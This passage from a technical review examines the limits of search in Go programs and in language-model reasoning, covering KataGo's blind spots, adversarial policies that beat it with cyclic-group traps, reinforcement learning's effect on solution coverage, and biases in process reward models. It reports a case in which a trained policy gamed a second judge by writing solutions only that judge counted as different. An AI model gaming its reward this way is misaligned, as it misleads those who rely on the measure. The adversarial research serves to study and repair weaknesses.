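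A low prior could explain why AlphaGo didn't anticipate move 78, but not its errors after Lee played it, because the search then started from the new position and no longer used that prior. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes tweets by Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, who placed the program's mistake at move 79. The value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and its estimate collapsed only at move 87. By this account, AlphaGo still had a better answer to move 78, so failing to foresee the move did not lose the game by itself, and the value network then overrated AlphaGo's position for several moves.

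### Openings and shapes that self-play rarely reaches

The flying dagger is a long, complicated opening sequence in one corner of the board. *Flying dagger tesujis*, a forum guide based on computer analysis, describes some of its lines as outright blind spots for programs that learn without outside help. KataGo's developers provided such help by using human games and other outside data to choose 5 to 10% of the starting positions for self-play, according to the release notes for its *Experimental Neural Nets*. Some positions came with a hint, an unexpected and possibly good move that the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo still played out the games and learned from its own results. Such a hint directly addresses a low prior by giving visits to a move that would otherwise get few or none.

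*Vision transformer* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that trained without these positions. The program played at about the level of a strong professional, but it lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after falling behind in the flying dagger opening. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid that opening. Two games are little evidence, but they fit the idea that ordinary self-play doesn't repair this weakness.

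Wu wrote on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street in 2019 that Go programs had broader weaknesses in handling unusual shapes and fights between large groups across the board. Both occur in problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, which many players consider the hardest Go problem. One side has a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture on the next move, but capturing it at the wrong time loses a larger fight. In a normal game, such a string is almost always lost. Programs that had learned from normal games misjudged the position and missed many of the key moves, so both their values and their priors were probably wrong.

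Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors, starting from its strongest network. About 70% of the self-play games began from the problem or one of its variations, and the rest were ordinary games. Wu gave KataGo positions that human analysts had studied, but not the moves they recommended. KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found, though it found one of the strangest moves only in the last few days. It also suggested new moves. The best line known to human analysts had Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo's new line had White winning by 1 or 2.

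The training didn't remove every error. In a few lines, KataGo's estimates were still far from the results of deeper analysis, and in others it needed at least tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move. Volunteers continued the work, and KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a later version that trained for almost a year on this one problem. The same page offers a 9×9 network whose training included many positions that the main networks had misjudged. It is probably one of the strongest networks on 9×9, but it can no longer evaluate positions on other board sizes.

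More training may also introduce new errors. The forum user sunshower reported a position in which the highest-rated KataGo network of its size recommended a losing move even after 500,000 playouts. An older KataGo network had no difficulty with the position.

### Circular groups

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an adversary program solely to beat a fixed version of it. The adversary could consult KataGo's network during training, but in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The first adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a second adversary against the protected version.

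The second adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary lost to human amateurs, so its wins over KataGo didn't come from general skill at Go.

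For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. This points to an error in the values, because the endangered ring was already on the board.

Wu partly explains this in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group survives if it has two eyes, which are enclosed empty points that the opponent cannot fill. A common rule of thumb identifies false eyes from the stones at their corners. It usually works but can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why neural networks misjudge these groups.

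Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. One of the paper's authors, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Every program known to have the weakness used a convolutional network, which processes the board through small overlapping regions, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether that type of network was responsible. Their program instead used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary at 65,536 visits.

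More search helps against the trap. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and selected the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo preferred a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, the number used in the games, but preferred a winning move in eight of them with 500,000 visits.

But an adversary trained against deeper searches can learn to set traps further ahead. In the games that the final adversary won against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the loss came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where it searched much less. Wang and colleagues also returned to KataGo's last chance in five games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five after searching for a billion visits.

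A low prior for the saving move is unlikely to explain these last five failures. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a billion visits are enough to try any move with a prior above about 3 in a million. More probably, the search tried the saving move but did not rate it above the other moves. Low priors deeper in the tree could still contribute, because a search that explores the ring's capture too little will overrate the moves that allow it.

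### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

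Despite further repairs to KataGo, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) beat a December 2023 network with another cyclic attack in *Positional adversarial training*. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but didn't work against much deeper searches. After KataGo's developers added training positions for both attacks, Tseng and colleagues retrained their cyclic adversary and beat a May 2024 network by luring it into building a larger ring.

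| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games lost to the cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | No search | 100% |
| Before the repairs | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Before the repairs | 1 million | 82% |
| Before the repairs | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

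The first two rows include the rule against early passing, which made little difference at 4,096 visits. The figures for 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each. Each repaired network faced an adversary that had been trained further, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean that the May 2024 network was worse than its predecessor. For each network, deeper search reduced losses but didn't eliminate them. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

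Wang and colleagues did need more computation for each gain in win rate against the repaired networks than against the original one, and they think that much more training of this kind might make the computation needed to exploit KataGo impractical. Wu is less optimistic about a complete solution. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong. But the result of a fight depends on the sizes of the eyes, the empty points around each group and the number of groups involved, and there are too many combinations for the training positions to cover.

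### When deeper search chooses a worse move

The attacks show that more search can fail to correct an error. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) found that more search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. They tested KataGo on Go endgame puzzles for which an exact solver can calculate every winning move, including 22 difficult puzzles in which White moves first and can win by half a point.

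On the original versions of these puzzles, a strong KataGo network chose a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. Husna and Müller then doubled the visits ten times, up to 102,400. A weak network kept improving and reached about 60%. The strong network's success rate rose at first but then began to fall.

In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo gave a losing move a low prior but visited it more as the search continued. After 25,600 visits, that move was receiving almost all of them. KataGo's estimate for the winning move rose and then fell, and it never gave any candidate move more than a 40% chance of winning, although White wins with correct play.

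Another puzzle had four winning moves. KataGo found one of them after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move when it searched longer. Husna and Müller say this happened because KataGo couldn't distinguish the winning moves from the losing ones, whose estimates stayed high throughout. As with biased rollouts, more visits can't correct the choice if the evaluations favour the wrong move.

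These puzzles are artificial and few, and larger searches generally improved KataGo's results. But the same reversal has appeared in chess. Husna and Müller cite an earlier comparison of Leela Chess Zero, a program of the same type, with perfect endgame play. In some positions, the program's network suggested the correct move without search, but the program switched to a wrong move after a small search.

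## Which reasoning steps does the policy never propose?

A search over language model reasoning can only explore steps that the policy has written. Whether they include a needed step depends on how the search draws candidates and how the policy was trained.

### Two unlikely steps in a row

In the problem about two numbers and the sum of their cubes, the policy gave the useful identity a prior of 2%, so eight samples missed it 85% of the time. Many searches draw a node's children only once. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), an early use of MCTS with a language model, samples a fixed number of actions when the search expands a leaf and makes each one a child of that leaf. In such a search, the chance that the identity is among the node's children stays at 15% however many simulations follow.

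Suppose a harder problem needs two such steps in a row, each with a prior of 2%. With eight draws at every node, the first step appears in 15% of trees. The second appears below it in 15% of those, so only about 2.2% of trees contain both. With three such steps, the figure is 0.3%. These figures assume that the search expands the first step when it appears, which a poor score could prevent.

Sampling more children at each node raises the chance of drawing a rare step, but slowly. If the policy gives a step a 2% probability, the search needs 35 samples for an even chance of drawing it and 149 for a 95% chance. A tree with 149 children at each of two levels has 22,201 two-step openings, far more than most searches have the compute to explore.

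Branching alone doesn't improve the odds, either. A tree with eight children at each node has 64 two-step openings. If the policy wrote 64 independent solutions, they would include the right pair of steps about 2.5% of the time. The tree would include it slightly less often, because its 64 openings share only eight first steps. To do better than repeated sampling here, the search has to score the right first step highly and sample more than eight continuations from it.

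### Temperature, truncation and duplicates

Sampling settings can make an unlikely step much rarer than its prior suggests. Temperature, T, controls how randomly each token is chosen. The sampler raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the two openings to the cubes problem differ at a single token, where the policy gives the quadratic a probability of 98% and the identity 2%. At T = 0.6, a common setting in reasoning experiments, the identity's probability falls to 0.15%, and eight samples will all miss it about 99% of the time.

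Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and gives all the others a probability of zero. With p = 0.95, only the quadratic's token remains in this example. Brown and colleagues argue that unlimited sampling eventually solves every problem, but their argument requires every sequence to have a non-zero probability, which is not the case under truncation. However, truncation removes individual tokens rather than whole steps, and a step can usually be worded in many ways. If the policy can also reach the identity through an ordinary phrase such as "Note that", it may still propose the step.

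A higher temperature doesn't necessarily help. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled one trained model at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with p fixed at 0.95. Coverage with 256 samples was highest at 0.6.

Duplicates also use up the budget. Eight children may be eight wordings of the quadratic, and measures based on wording would still rate them as diverse. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tried to count approaches instead. They treat two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions differ in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint. Two people independently labelled each of 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 80% of them. A language model judge matched the final human labels on 85%, which is good enough for averages but leaves individual counts uncertain.

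Standard measures, such as shared word sequences, usually distinguished a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two. They did much worse when both sets contained several approaches. In one test, light rewording made two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches.

The judge counted an average of 2.3 approaches among 16 correct solutions from the small model Qwen2.5-3B, although every test problem had at least three that worked. After reinforcement learning, the average was 1.8. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it fell from 1.96 to 1.76. The problems were fairly easy, since each version of the smaller model had to solve them at least 16 times. The counts also cover only finished solutions, and eight candidates for a single step could be more or less varied.

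Lee and colleagues found it hard to train for variety. One existing method rewards differences in wording, and 80.6% of the extra variety it produced was between solutions with the same approach. They then rewarded the number of approaches counted by a second judge. By the original judge's count, this produced fewer approaches than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the policy had learned to write solutions that only the second judge counted as different. Sets of solutions with more approaches did, however, give higher coverage and better best-of-N results than sets of the same size with fewer approaches, in all three models they tested.

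### Letting the tree widen

Progressive widening, which Coulom introduced for Go in 2007, adds children to a node as its visits increase. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Comprehensive Exploration in LLM-Based Automatic Heuristic Design* (2025) uses it in a search guided by a language model. A common rule allows about k · n^α children after n visits, where k and α are constants. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, a node has eight children after 64 visits, 35 after 1,225 and 149 after about 22,000. The chance of having drawn a step that the policy samples with 2% probability therefore rises from 15% to 50% and then to 95%. If the node were limited to eight children, the chance would stay at 15%.

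The search still has difficulty finding two unlikely steps in a row. Once it has drawn the first, it needs another 1,225 visits to that step's node for an even chance of drawing the second, and it may spend those visits on sibling nodes instead.

When a Go program widens its search tree, it picks new children from a list of legal moves, so each one is a different move. A search over language model reasoning samples again from the same policy, so a new child may only reword an earlier step, and it can't be a step that truncated sampling has excluded entirely. Widening gives the search more chances to find a step it missed by chance, but it doesn't change which steps the policy tends to propose.

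*Wider or Deeper?* (2025) lets the search choose between adding a new child and continuing from an existing one. Its behavior can range from repeated sampling, which only adds children to the root, to only extending the latest attempt.

### The cost of an unlikely solution

How long would a search take to reach an unlikely solution if it never lost a step? Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, prove an upper limit for problems in which the program can list every action. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, always expands the partial solution with the lowest cost

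d / π

where d is the number of nodes on the path, counting the root, and π is the product of the policy's probabilities for its steps. The search reaches a solution after at most d/π expansions. If there are several solutions, the one with the smallest d/π sets the limit.

Suppose the search reaches a solution where d/π equals c. Every node expanded so far has a d/π of at most c, so at the tip of each branch d is at most π · c. A branch has no more than d nodes, so the whole tree has no more than c times the sum of the tips' probabilities. That sum is at most 1 because each node divides its probability among its children, so the search has expanded at most c nodes.

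The formula needs the depth because a search that always expanded the most probable partial solution could be trapped by a policy that started repeating itself with certainty. Each repetition would keep the same probability, say 1/2, so the search would never turn to a solution with a probability of 1/4. Language models do get stuck this way. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, about 7% of the base model's responses to competition problems ended in repetition.

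The limit grows quickly when a solution contains unlikely steps. The table shows the limit for a ten-step solution in which each step has a probability of 90% unless stated otherwise.

| Unlikely steps in the solution | Most expansions needed |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Two at 2% | about 64,000 |
| Two at 0.1% | about 26 million |
| One at zero, after truncation | no limit |

These are upper limits, and a lucky search can finish sooner. But *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) proves, for a closely related cost, that more than (θ − 1)/B nodes have a cost of at most θ, where B is the average number of children. If a solution has a cost of 64,000 and nodes have eight children, about 8,000 nodes have a cost no higher than the solution's, and the search may have to expand nearly all of them first. A different search method can't remove the problem in general, since *Policy-Guided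 Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) proves a worst-case lower bound for every search algorithm, whether or not it uses the policy. A good value model can still save much of the work on a particular problem.

The guarantee is weaker for written reasoning because nobody can list all the possible steps. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to steps proposed by a language model. Its version of the bound limits the work needed to find a solution in a given tree, and doesn't apply if the policy left the solution out of that tree.

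The Levin limit also depends on the probability of a single wording of a solution. If a solution has a hundred equally likely wordings, each has only a hundredth of the total probability. For repeated sampling up to a maximum length, Orseau and colleagues prove that the expected number of expansions is at most that length divided by the total probability of *all* solutions within it. Levin tree search is therefore better suited to finding one rare solution, and sampling to problems where many paths succeed.

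### Reinforcement learning and coverage

Because of the Levin limit, it matters how training changes the probability of rare solutions. Models used for reasoning are often trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Researchers agree that this raises accuracy on a single attempt, but they disagree about whether it adds new solutions or concentrates probability on some the model could already find, making others less likely.

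Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They sampled both versions at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p of 0.95. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

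Yue and colleagues considered two simple explanations. One is that the trained model's output is less random. Raising its temperature until its randomness matched the base model's helped slightly but didn't close the gap. The other is that the base model was guessing. To check this, they took problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and read the solutions to those that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid argument for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six. This sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

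Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, by contrast raised coverage at every number of samples. This suggests that the training method matters, since a distilled model sees solutions it might never have written itself.

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, a method for continuing reinforcement learning much longer without letting the policy collapse onto a few outputs. Its developers argue that it expands what a small model can solve, but four of them also worked on a later study that found the opposite in most cases. That study, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), compared the base model and the ProRL models on each question, using between 1,024 and 16,384 samples. Across about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never solved but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On AIME 2024, with 8,192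 samples, the first ProRL model solved 83.3% of the problems and the base model solved 93.3%, a difference of three problems.

ProRL did better outside mathematics, where it made 39 of its 48 gains. On some puzzles it kept its lead even at the largest budget. Where it gained no coverage, it could still be much more efficient. On a difficult graph-colouring task, accuracy on one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, although both models solved every problem with 2,048 attempts. A search that draws eight candidates would work much better with the trained model on that task. The losses were also smaller in the larger models that Wu and colleagues tested. One with 14 billion parameters gained 8 questions and lost 23.

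### When training does add solutions

Training can teach a model to solve new problems even when its coverage falls overall. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a base model learned during ordinary training to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

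Chen and colleagues blame the losses in pass@256 on training too long on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on the problem can barely raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already favours. The estimate is rough, because a single success may be lucky, but the measurements fit the explanation. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. There were no correct attempts to reinforce, so the training presumably worked by making wrong attempts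 less likely.

In the most common form of this training, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because each solution's learning signal depends on how far its reward is from the group's average. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 difficult problems in each of three rounds, followed by reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is strong evidence that coverage can grow, although part of what was new came from the teacher.

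The clearest gains without a teacher come from tasks that the base model has hardly learned. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model to navigate mazes shown as images. The base model never solved the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The trained model learned a pattern of operations that was absent from its training examples. The base model could write this pattern but very rarely did so for puzzles that needed it.

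*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when earlier training had barely covered the task and the new problems were just beyond what the model could do. Standard mathematics benchmarks probably don't meet the first condition, because earlier training has already covered similar problems.

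### What a finite number of samples can show

If a model fails in all of k independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/k. That is 1.2% for 256 attempts, 0.6% for 512 and 0.04% for 8,192. Zero successes in 512 attempts at a maze therefore show that the base model rarely solves it, not that it never could. For a search that draws eight samples per node, raising a rare success to 10% makes a real difference, whether or not the base model could already have found the solution.

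Solutions that a base model can already produce often look new after training if the base model is sampled only a few times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level word problems that a base model got wrong on its single most likely attempt and the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. One check covered 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved within eight attempts. The starting model solved 87 of them with 56 more attempts, and only three of the 121 turned out to be real differences between the models.

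Very large samples have the opposite problem, because wrong reasoning can reach the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 uniformly random guesses would almost certainly include the correct one. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model with more varied answers gets more chances to be right by accident. Part of the base model's lead over ProRL on AIME 2024 could come from lucky guesses.

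Yang's study also looked at individual steps, which are more relevant to search. A language model compared a correct solution from the trained model with a wrong one from the starting model and named the step that made the difference. Another reader then looked for that step in the starting model's other attempts. On problems the starting model had never solved, where some of its attempts had run out of space, only 1 of 57 such steps was missing. On problems it sometimes solved, the step often appeared even in its wrong attempts, but they failed to carry it through. This suggests that many apparent omissions are failures to carry out a good idea. However, Yang's starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, so the result may not apply to ordinary base models.

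Zhang and colleagues showed that the trade-off between accuracy and variety in a policy is partly avoidable. They had a base model write the solution but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The table gives coverage on 120 AIME problems for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Policy | 1 sample | 16 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples |
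|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The combination was nearly as accurate as the trained model on one attempt and solved more problems when given many attempts. Its solutions also began in more varied ways. Among 16 solutions to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. Much of this difference is only wording, since the trained model usually began with the same phrase. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 for the base model to 8.0 for the trained model.

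The combination's lead over the trained model at 256 samples is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The combination also runs both models for every token, so it uses more computation for the same number of samples. The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the results apply to the strongest current systems.

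## What do process reward models systematically get wrong?

A process reward model (PRM) learns to score reasoning steps from examples labelled right or wrong. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the model learns the error and repeats it in every search. Most of the PRMs tested below accept too many wrong steps. Those trained on labels from rollouts can also score a correct step as wrong because the solution is hard to finish from there.

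### Where step labels come from

The most direct method is to have people read solutions and mark each step. The solutions to MATH problems in PRM800K, a widely used collection, were labelled this way. The work is slow, and *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) needed more than 500 hours of human labour to label 200 solutions to olympiad problems. People also disagree. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026), three annotators looked for the first error in each solution and could discuss disagreements over two rounds. In one of the nine subject areas, mixed logical reasoning, one annotator still disagreed with the other two on 28% of the solutions that stayed in the set.

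Math-Shepherd (2023) labels each step using rollouts instead of human annotators. A language model called the completer continues from each step to a final answer several times, and the label depends on how many of these answers are right. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes OmegaPRM, a variant that needs less computation because it looks for the first error by binary search. It runs rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution, then searches later steps if some succeed and earlier steps if all fail. A 16-step solution needs about four checks instead of 16.

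A strong language model can also judge the steps. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was given the correct final answers and labelled the steps of 35,000 solutions, and a much smaller model then learned to predict those labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no human labels and trains a PRM on a language model's judgements. In both cases, the PRM can learn the judge's mistakes.

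Finally, a program can check some steps. *VeriBound* (2026) studies PRMs trained with formal verification tools, which test a statement against exact rules. But many steps in an ordinary written solution have no obvious translation into a tool's language. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) had an exact check for every step, but only because its tasks were limited to simple sets of rules that permit or forbid an action.

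### What eight rollouts measure

A common way to label a step is to run eight rollouts from it and mark it correct if at least one reaches the right answer. In the problem about two numbers and the sum of their cubes, suppose the completer finishes correctly only 5% of the time after the identity. All eight rollouts then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the step is usually marked incorrect even though it is sound.

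Suppose another solution begins with the claim that both numbers are greater than 3. This is false because one of them is 5 − √5, or about 2.76, but the completer can ignore the claim and still reach 400. If it does so 40% of the time, the rule labels the false step correct with probability 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%.

More rollouts reduce the first error but not the second. With 64 rollouts, the sound step is mislabeled only about 4% of the time, but the false step passes almost every time. A wrong step after which the completer reaches the right answer just 5% of the time would also pass 96% of the time. Requiring more successes doesn't help with this pair, because the false step meets any such requirement more often than the sound one does. Using the share of successful rollouts as the label doesn't help either, since the false step then averages 0.40 and the sound one 0.05.

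The rollouts therefore estimate the chance that this completer reaches the right answer, not whether the step is correct. That chance is what an outcome value model should predict.

Training on many solutions averages out the chance variation in individual labels but not the bias. The average label is still 0.34 for the sound step and 0.98 for the false one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a verifier's error random if, given whether the response is correct, the error doesn't depend on the problem or the response. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response. The trained model's low score for the identity is systematic because it depends on the method the step uses.

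### Rollouts, judges and people compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs from the same starting model on labels from different sources. They tested them on ProcessBench, a set of model-written mathematics solutions in which people marked the first error, if any. A PRM must identify that exact step or accept an error-free solution. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its success rates on wrong and correct solutions, so a PRM that accepts everything scores 0.

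In the table, the F1 scores are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench, while the two columns before them cover only OlympiadBench, one of the harder parts.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | First errors located | Correct solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, original Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 7.4% | 93.8% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 |
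| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |

The human labels gave the best result with the least data, although they covered only problems from MATH. The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollout labels rejected 59% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 3% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This fits the arithmetic above, since a completer often fails on a hard problem even after a sound step. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that the completer can usually solve, the same rollout labels gave the best F1 of all four sources.

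Bias in rollout labels can make a PRM too harsh or too lenient, depending on the completer and the problems. The PRM trained on the older Math-Shepherd data was too lenient. It accepted nearly every correct solution but missed or misplaced almost every error.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on that subset did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They repeated the procedure on 3 million solutions and kept 1.5 million. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached an F1 of 73.5, and a 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3.

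They also tried labelling a step correct only if more than one of the eight rollouts succeeded. Results got worse as the required number rose. In their data, rejecting sound steps from which the completer rarely reached the right answer apparently did more harm than accepting wrong steps from which it still reached it.

Consensus filtering can't remove an error that the judge and the completer share. It probably also leaves the PRM's training data with fewer examples of unusual methods. If the judge correctly accepts an unusual step but the completer can't finish the solution from it, the two disagree, and the filter discards the solution along with the completer's wrong label.

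### Overcredit bias

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that PRMs tend to give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, which it calls overcredit bias. Its main evidence comes from PRMBench, a benchmark made by having a language model insert errors into correct solutions.

| Scorer | Sound steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
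| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained with consensus filtering, has a false-positive rate of 69.3% and a false-negative rate of less than 5%. The errors in PRMBench are artificial, so these rates may not hold for mistakes that models make naturally.

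Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias partly to an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because a solution with many correct steps can fail on a single wrong one. The usual training loss treats each step separately, so when a step is hard to classify, leaning towards "correct" tends to lower the loss.

GenPRM-7B doesn't fit this account. It writes out an analysis before judging a step, and in this test it rejected almost half of the sound steps. That result may depend on the set-up. Agrawal and colleagues report an overall PRMBench score of 50.5 for GenPRM-7B, but *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.4 for the same model.

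The proposed correction, called PRISM, trains on comparisons. Each example consists of a partial solution, a good next step and a bad next step, and the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the good and the bad step, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters. If the good step scores 0.85 and the bad one 0.80, the usual loss pushes the bad step's score hard towards 0, even though it may share most of its reasoning with the good step. The comparison loss only widens the gap.

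PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from the same solution and used them as bad next steps because they come too early. This brought the total to roughly 220,000 pairs. They discarded some as too difficult and trained on the rest from easy to hard.

On PRMBench, PRISM lowered the false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised its false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. Training on the enlarged data with the usual loss only reduced the false-positive rate to 67.0%. PRISM also gave a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across a range of cutoffs.

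The results on ProcessBench are less encouraging, with average F1 falling from about 73.0 to 72.3. On OlympiadBench, the model located 58.5% of first errors, up from 54.6%, but it also rejected 27.4% of correct solutions, up from 14.5%. On these natural errors, PRISM seems mainly to have made the model stricter. Training on artificial bad steps might also make a PRM mark down sound shortcuts, because a step that skips ahead looks like one taken from later in the solution. This is a guess, but it would be worth testing before using such a PRM to search for unusual solutions.

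### Learning from final answers without rollouts

Rollout labels depend on a completer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids using one by training a PRM on whole solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is right. The PRM has to infer which steps are wrong, using the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is correct.

For each partial solution, the model estimates the probability p_t that it contains an error by step t. It then combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution,

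Σ w_t p_t, with w_t proportional to exp(p_t / α)

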